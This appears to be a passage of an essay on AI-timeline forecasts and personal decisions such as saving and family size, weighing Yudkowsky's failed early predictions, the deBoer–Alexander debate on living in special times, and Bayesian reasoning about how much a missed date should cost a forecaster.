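No survey seems to connect AI timelines with either family size or the decision to leave university. The Pew Research Center asked American adults without children whether each of ten possible reasons for not having any was a major reason, a minor one or not a reason. Cohen (2026), in *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, reviewed the answers and found that the dominant reasons were personal preferences, namely not wanting children, not liking them, or wanting other things more. Pew did not list AI, so the survey can't show whether AI mattered to anybody, but the answers leave room for only a small effect.

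### How they compare with the early believers

Far more people now know about the idea, though nobody has counted how many base life decisions on it. The Extropy Institute had about 360 paid-up members in 1995. The interviews and threads from recent years describe perhaps two dozen people who changed something in their lives because of AI, and only a handful who stopped saving. The group they come from must be much larger than the extropians were, since working on AI safety is now an ordinary job. If the Boston Fed's sample is representative, more than ten million American workers fear for their jobs, but they should be counted separately.

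The best-known believers are also better off. In 2011 the Singularity Institute's employees had no retirement savings plan. Its co-founder and its president could now both retire, and Henry can give away a third of his income. An empty 401(k) does little harm to people in that position. Those who left university or spent their savings have more to lose, and less is known about their finances.

People in both generations usually hedge. The LessWrong member who felt embarrassed in about 2010 for still paying into a 401(k) acted much like people in the recent threads, who save a little less, take a holiday and keep the rest invested. Kokotajlo, whose savings are shrinking, is an exception, as are the researchers who plan to spend everything within a few years. Blair gave up a degree but gained experience in a growing field, which would be useful if her forecast proved wrong.

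The clearest difference from earlier believers is that more outsiders now agree with them. In 2001 Yudkowsky could not persuade his own mailing list of his dates. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In November 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected these changes of mind and the views of many sceptics. One of the sceptics, Tadepalli (2026), argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research need not lead quickly to AI that surpasses experts in every other field.

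The wider public also worries about AI, but usually about its effect on jobs and inequality. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*), as are 55 per cent of those under 30 (Stan 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). Pew also surveyed 37 countries and found widespread pessimism about both jobs and inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People with those fears expect to need money in old age and may have trouble earning it, whereas Soares doubts that he will reach old age.

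## How far do the old cases apply to today's predictions?

Yudkowsky once expected a singularity by about 2008, and he now expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. He still works at the institute he co-founded in 2000, and he sounds no less sure of himself. Readers can reasonably ask why anyone should change their life because of predictions from people who have been wrong about this before.

The objection fits some of today's forecasters better than others. As recently as 2018, Kokotajlo thought AGI would arrive around 2070, so he hasn't always predicted that it was near. But Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the arguments that newer forecasters use, and they could have picked up his overconfidence along with his ideas.

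### Yudkowsky's track record

Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* after Yudkowsky published a post that treated humanity's early death as virtually certain. The post alarmed many readers even though it contained no substantial new arguments, so Garfinkel concluded that they were simply trusting Yudkowsky. He thought that newcomers knew about Yudkowsky's achievements but not his mistakes, and that his estimates of the danger from AI deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

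Garfinkel called two of his examples fairly clear-cut: Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction of extinction through nanotechnology, and his institute's 2001 guess that it would build superhuman AI by about 2010. The others are harder to judge. One is Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would leap ahead suddenly, inside a single project, without needing much computing power. People who work on AI safety still disagree about parts of this view.

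One reader, in an almost line-by-line reply to the post, complained that anybody could compile an equally damning list about any other leading effective altruist. Garfinkel had already described his examples as "cherry-picked". He later said he had read old papers and mailing lists and used the examples that came to mind first. He had planned to call them the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

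Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the problem with this kind of selection when answering people who dismiss the dangers of AI because earlier generations worried needlessly about coffee. His example was someone who looks for reasons why Russia will win a war and reports that it has good tanks. A listener learns almost nothing from this, because any army is better than its enemy at something.

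Garfinkel had little room to pick only failures. His two clear examples are both forecasts about world-changing technology by Yudkowsky, who had made few of those by 2001. The fuller list of early predictions includes some whose dates haven't passed yet, so nobody could have chosen it only for its failures. All of Yudkowsky's forecasts on that list that have come due were wrong.

His defender also pointed out that he was barely twenty in 1999, and compared quoting what he said then to digging up a school essay. The defender admitted believing at school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one.

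The institute had labelled its 2001 estimate "only a guess", and the defender thought a range of 2005 to 2020 expressed about 70 per cent confidence, not 90. The defender read the institute's sentence fairly but was too lenient on Yudkowsky himself, who was much more confident in the same range.

Whether Yudkowsky learned from these mistakes matters more now than how young he was. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's writing about his early errors mostly explained why he had taken so long to worry about AI, not why his dates had been wrong. Someone in the discussion offered a partial answer, an imaginary conversation in which Yudkowsky makes fun of a "certain teenaged futurist" who gave 2020 as his date. Yudkowsky's character says that hardly anyone attached probabilities to forecasts in 1999, and credits the young man with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed".

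Yudkowsky has since called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Refusing to name them protects him from another failed date but gives outsiders less to check.

Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. One critic had argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record, because most people with clean records never made a big claim. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but thought this was a separate matter from whether his probabilities were reliable. He added that people can arrive at an idea early because they are overconfident.

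Garfinkel's distinction is the important one for somebody deciding whether to pay into a pension. An original thinker may be the first to notice a danger, but the saver needs to know how likely it is and how soon it could come.

### Can anyone expect to live at the decisive moment?

Another objection does not depend on the early forecasters' record. In his 2024 essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer argued that people should be extremely sceptical of any claim that they live at a turning point in human history. Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in space, and deBoer wanted people to assume the same about their own lifetime's place in history.

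He supposed that humans have existed for 250,000 years and will last another 50,000. A 100-year life then covers about 0.03 per cent of the total (he wrote 0.33 per cent, misplacing the decimal point), so he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within it. He accepted that somebody has to live in special times, but he wanted extraordinary evidence that we do, because people naturally overrate their own era. He listed Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Alexander as examples, along with Hanson, who has spent years arguing that human-level AI is far away.

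In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander replied that deBoer's calculation works only for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. He pointed out that perhaps the closest humanity has come to destroying itself was in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether a warning of American missiles was real. That timing would be an astonishing coincidence if nuclear war had been equally likely in every year, as deBoer's method assumes, but nobody could have started one in the Stone Age.

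For other events, Alexander counted people instead of years. About 7 per cent of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, so there is roughly a 7 per cent chance that the greatest playwright so far is among them.

For inventions, which depend on technological progress, Alexander tried to measure how much of that progress had happened since deBoer was born. World output had tripled in that time, from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion. Two-thirds of today's output is therefore growth from deBoer's lifetime, but his lifetime's share of history's progress is smaller if each doubling counts equally. Counting doublings, Alexander got about 20 per cent from output and 15 per cent from productivity. He settled on 15 per cent as the chance that a lifetime like deBoer's would contain the biggest advance in history so far.

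He then followed Hanson in defining a singularity as a change as large as the arrival of farming or industry. There have been two of those, so he doubled the figure and got a starting estimate of about 30 per cent per lifetime.

This is rough, but it shows that deBoer's 0.03 per cent is the wrong place to start. It doesn't make a singularity in the next few years likely either, because 30 per cent spread evenly over an eighty-year life is only about 4 per cent per decade. Anyone who gives a much higher figure needs evidence about this particular decade. Alexander agreed that such evidence should quickly overwhelm the starting estimate. He wrote that a newborn has only a 0.05 per cent chance of being in Los Angeles, but should forget that number on seeing the Hollywood sign through the window.

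DeBoer answered in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that technological progress had slowed since about 1970. He imagined an American moved from the 1910s to 1960, who would find plumbing, electricity and refrigerators in nearly every home and learn that infant mortality had fallen from about 15 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Someone moved from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of familiar things, and infant mortality down to 0.6 per cent. He also objected that, by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary.

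They did, and deBoer's own example suggests that the people of the 1910s would have been right. His point about the slowdown is a serious problem for anyone who, like Kurzweil, extends a smooth historical curve upwards. It is a weaker reply to people who are looking at what AI systems can already do. In 2024 deBoer could describe these systems as mainly a source of mediocre student essays and fantasy football logos, but that description is now badly out of date.

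A decisive period could also last for centuries, so someone who believes we are living in one may still need a pension. The philosopher William MacAskill begins a paper on the subject by quoting Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries" would be the most important in history.

In 2026 deBoer replaced the general principle with a dated prediction, offering to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the economy before February 2029. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer says he chose measures such as unemployment, output and wages because people can't keep redefining them as they can "AGI" or "the Singularity". The bet is a much better test than counting the years since humans evolved, though it will settle only what happens in the next few years.

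### How much trust should a missed date cost?

A forecaster who misses a date should lose some trust, but how much depends on how sure they were. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

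The doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous, so three safe doses prove very little. A listener might start out thinking that someone who claims a 2 per cent chance of disaster each time is as likely to be right as an optimist who sees no risk. Three safe results would then lower the listener's trust in the claim only from 50 per cent to about 48.5 per cent. If the claim were a 90 per cent chance each time, three safe results should lower that trust almost to zero.

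Yudkowsky's early predictions were much closer to the second kind. Imagine a reader in 2001 who gave equal weight to two views. One put the chance of a singularity by the end of 2020 at 95 per cent, and the other put it at 10 per cent. When 2020 ended without one, the reader's trust in the confident view should have fallen to:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

If the bolder view had given only a 30 per cent chance, trust in it would have fallen from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. Vinge loses much less trust than Yudkowsky because his window ran to 2030 and he explained how he might be wrong.

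Alexander's doctor is a good comparison only if the danger rises with each step. Any drug becomes poisonous at some dose, and Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI never became powerful enough to be dangerous. DeBoer expects AI to improve lives without transforming them, so he would not accept the comparison.

Recent warnings also include fewer failed dated predictions than people tend to assume. One writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that met their standard. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, and the replies missed the nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky had expected before 2015. But several of the supposed false alarms were undated calls for regulation. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, a common target, said in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI would arrive in five to twenty years, so his prediction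 can't be called a failure until 2043.

### What forecasters can measure now

The biggest difference between the old predictions and the new ones is that forecasters now have capable AI systems to test. In the 1990s they could measure the speed of computers, but they had to guess how much speed a mind needs, and the guesses at Vinge's 1992 workshop differed by a factor of millions. Yudkowsky's 2001 date depended mostly on his own design, which sceptics couldn't test because it hadn't been built.

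Today's forecasts can turn out wrong within months. One effective altruist published a review of their own predictions for 2025 and found that they had slightly overestimated AI's performance on standard tests and far underestimated AI companies' revenue. For 2026 they predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Readers can check that forecast when the year ends.

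*AI 2027* gets regular updates, which have moved its dates both later and earlier as new results came in. The evidence in 2001 for a singularity in 2008 included no regular tests against new results.

These measurements depend on the kind of task and how often the AI has to succeed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how a researcher came to expect faster progress after two new models did much better than the researcher had predicted. The researcher expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks were easy to check and needed no new ideas. If the AI had to succeed nine times out of ten, the researcher expected the limit to be more like hours or days. A company that wants to replace an employee cares about the higher success rate, and about work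 that is hard to check.

Some of the current evidence is also self-reported, which makes it less reliable than a test score. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI had made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later they put the figure at four times. They may well be exaggerating, but that alone would explain the rise only if the exaggeration had also grown quickly.

Forecasters still rely on judgment, much as Moravec did, to get from these results to a date for AGI. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, Alexander gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. By AGI he meant AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of office and other knowledge jobs. He pointed to METR's measurements, which show exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But he did not know how much AI would speed up its own development,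 and didn't think anyone else did either.

### What a poor record does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how to combine a group's bad record with better evidence. The numbers are invented. Start with a 20 per cent chance that AI will transform the world within ten years. Suppose that a certain group would say "soon" 95 per cent of the time if this was true, and 80 per cent of the time if it was false, because its members are excitable. Now the group says "soon". The chance becomes:

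(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

The group's warning barely changed the estimate, because the group would probably have given it anyway. The same warning from a more careful group that gave false alarms only 10 per cent of the time would have raised the estimate to about 70 per cent.

If separate evidence, such as test results, is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the chance rises from 23 per cent to about 60 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, including the 4 per cent per decade that follows from Alexander's reply to deBoer, and for evidence that is only one and a half times as likely when the claim is true.

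| Starting chance | After the group says "soon" | With weak evidence (1.5 times) | With strong evidence (5 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 7% | 20% |
| 20% | 23% | 31% | 60% |
| 50% | 54% | 64% | 86% |

The group's poor record never lowers the chance below its starting value. It would do so only if members were more likely to say "soon" when it was false than when it was true, and nothing in the early history suggests that. A person can therefore ignore Yudkowsky's opinion almost entirely and still think that AI will transform the world within ten years. Most of the disagreement should be about the strength of the separate evidence, since a sceptic and a believer could look at the same test results and choose different columns.

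People can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the group says "soon" because of the test results, its opinion and the results are not two independent reasons. The opinions of people who listen to each other are not independent either. Alexander says that he mostly defers to the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. Kokotajlo in turn adjusted one of his estimates partly out of respect for other researchers' opinions. One LessWrong member moved their date to 2027 or 2028 because of what employees of OpenAI and xAI were posting online. Muehlhauser found a similar problem in the forecasts from the Extropians and SL4 lists.

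### Right about the direction, wrong by twenty years

The difference between a singularity in 2030 and one in 2050 matters much more to somebody planning a life than to somebody who only wants to know whether AI is important. Twenty years is half of a forty-year career, and nearly all the working time a 45-year-old has left. It is also longer than most people can put off having children.

Several informed sceptics disagree with the forecasters mainly about speed. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. Their $5,000 bet runs until the end of 2044. Even if Karnofsky wins in the last year, a person who spent their savings in 2026 because they agreed with him would have had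 to get by without them for eighteen years.

Even an accurate date for AGI would leave much of this uncertainty. Alexander gives only a 50 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90 per cent of them. He notes that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. Regulation could slow the adoption of AI, though AI might also speed it up by installing itself and training the staff.

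His dates for AGI are spread widely enough to affect almost any plan. On his forecast, a thirty-year-old has a one in four chance of seeing AGI by 31, and the same chance of turning 49 without it.
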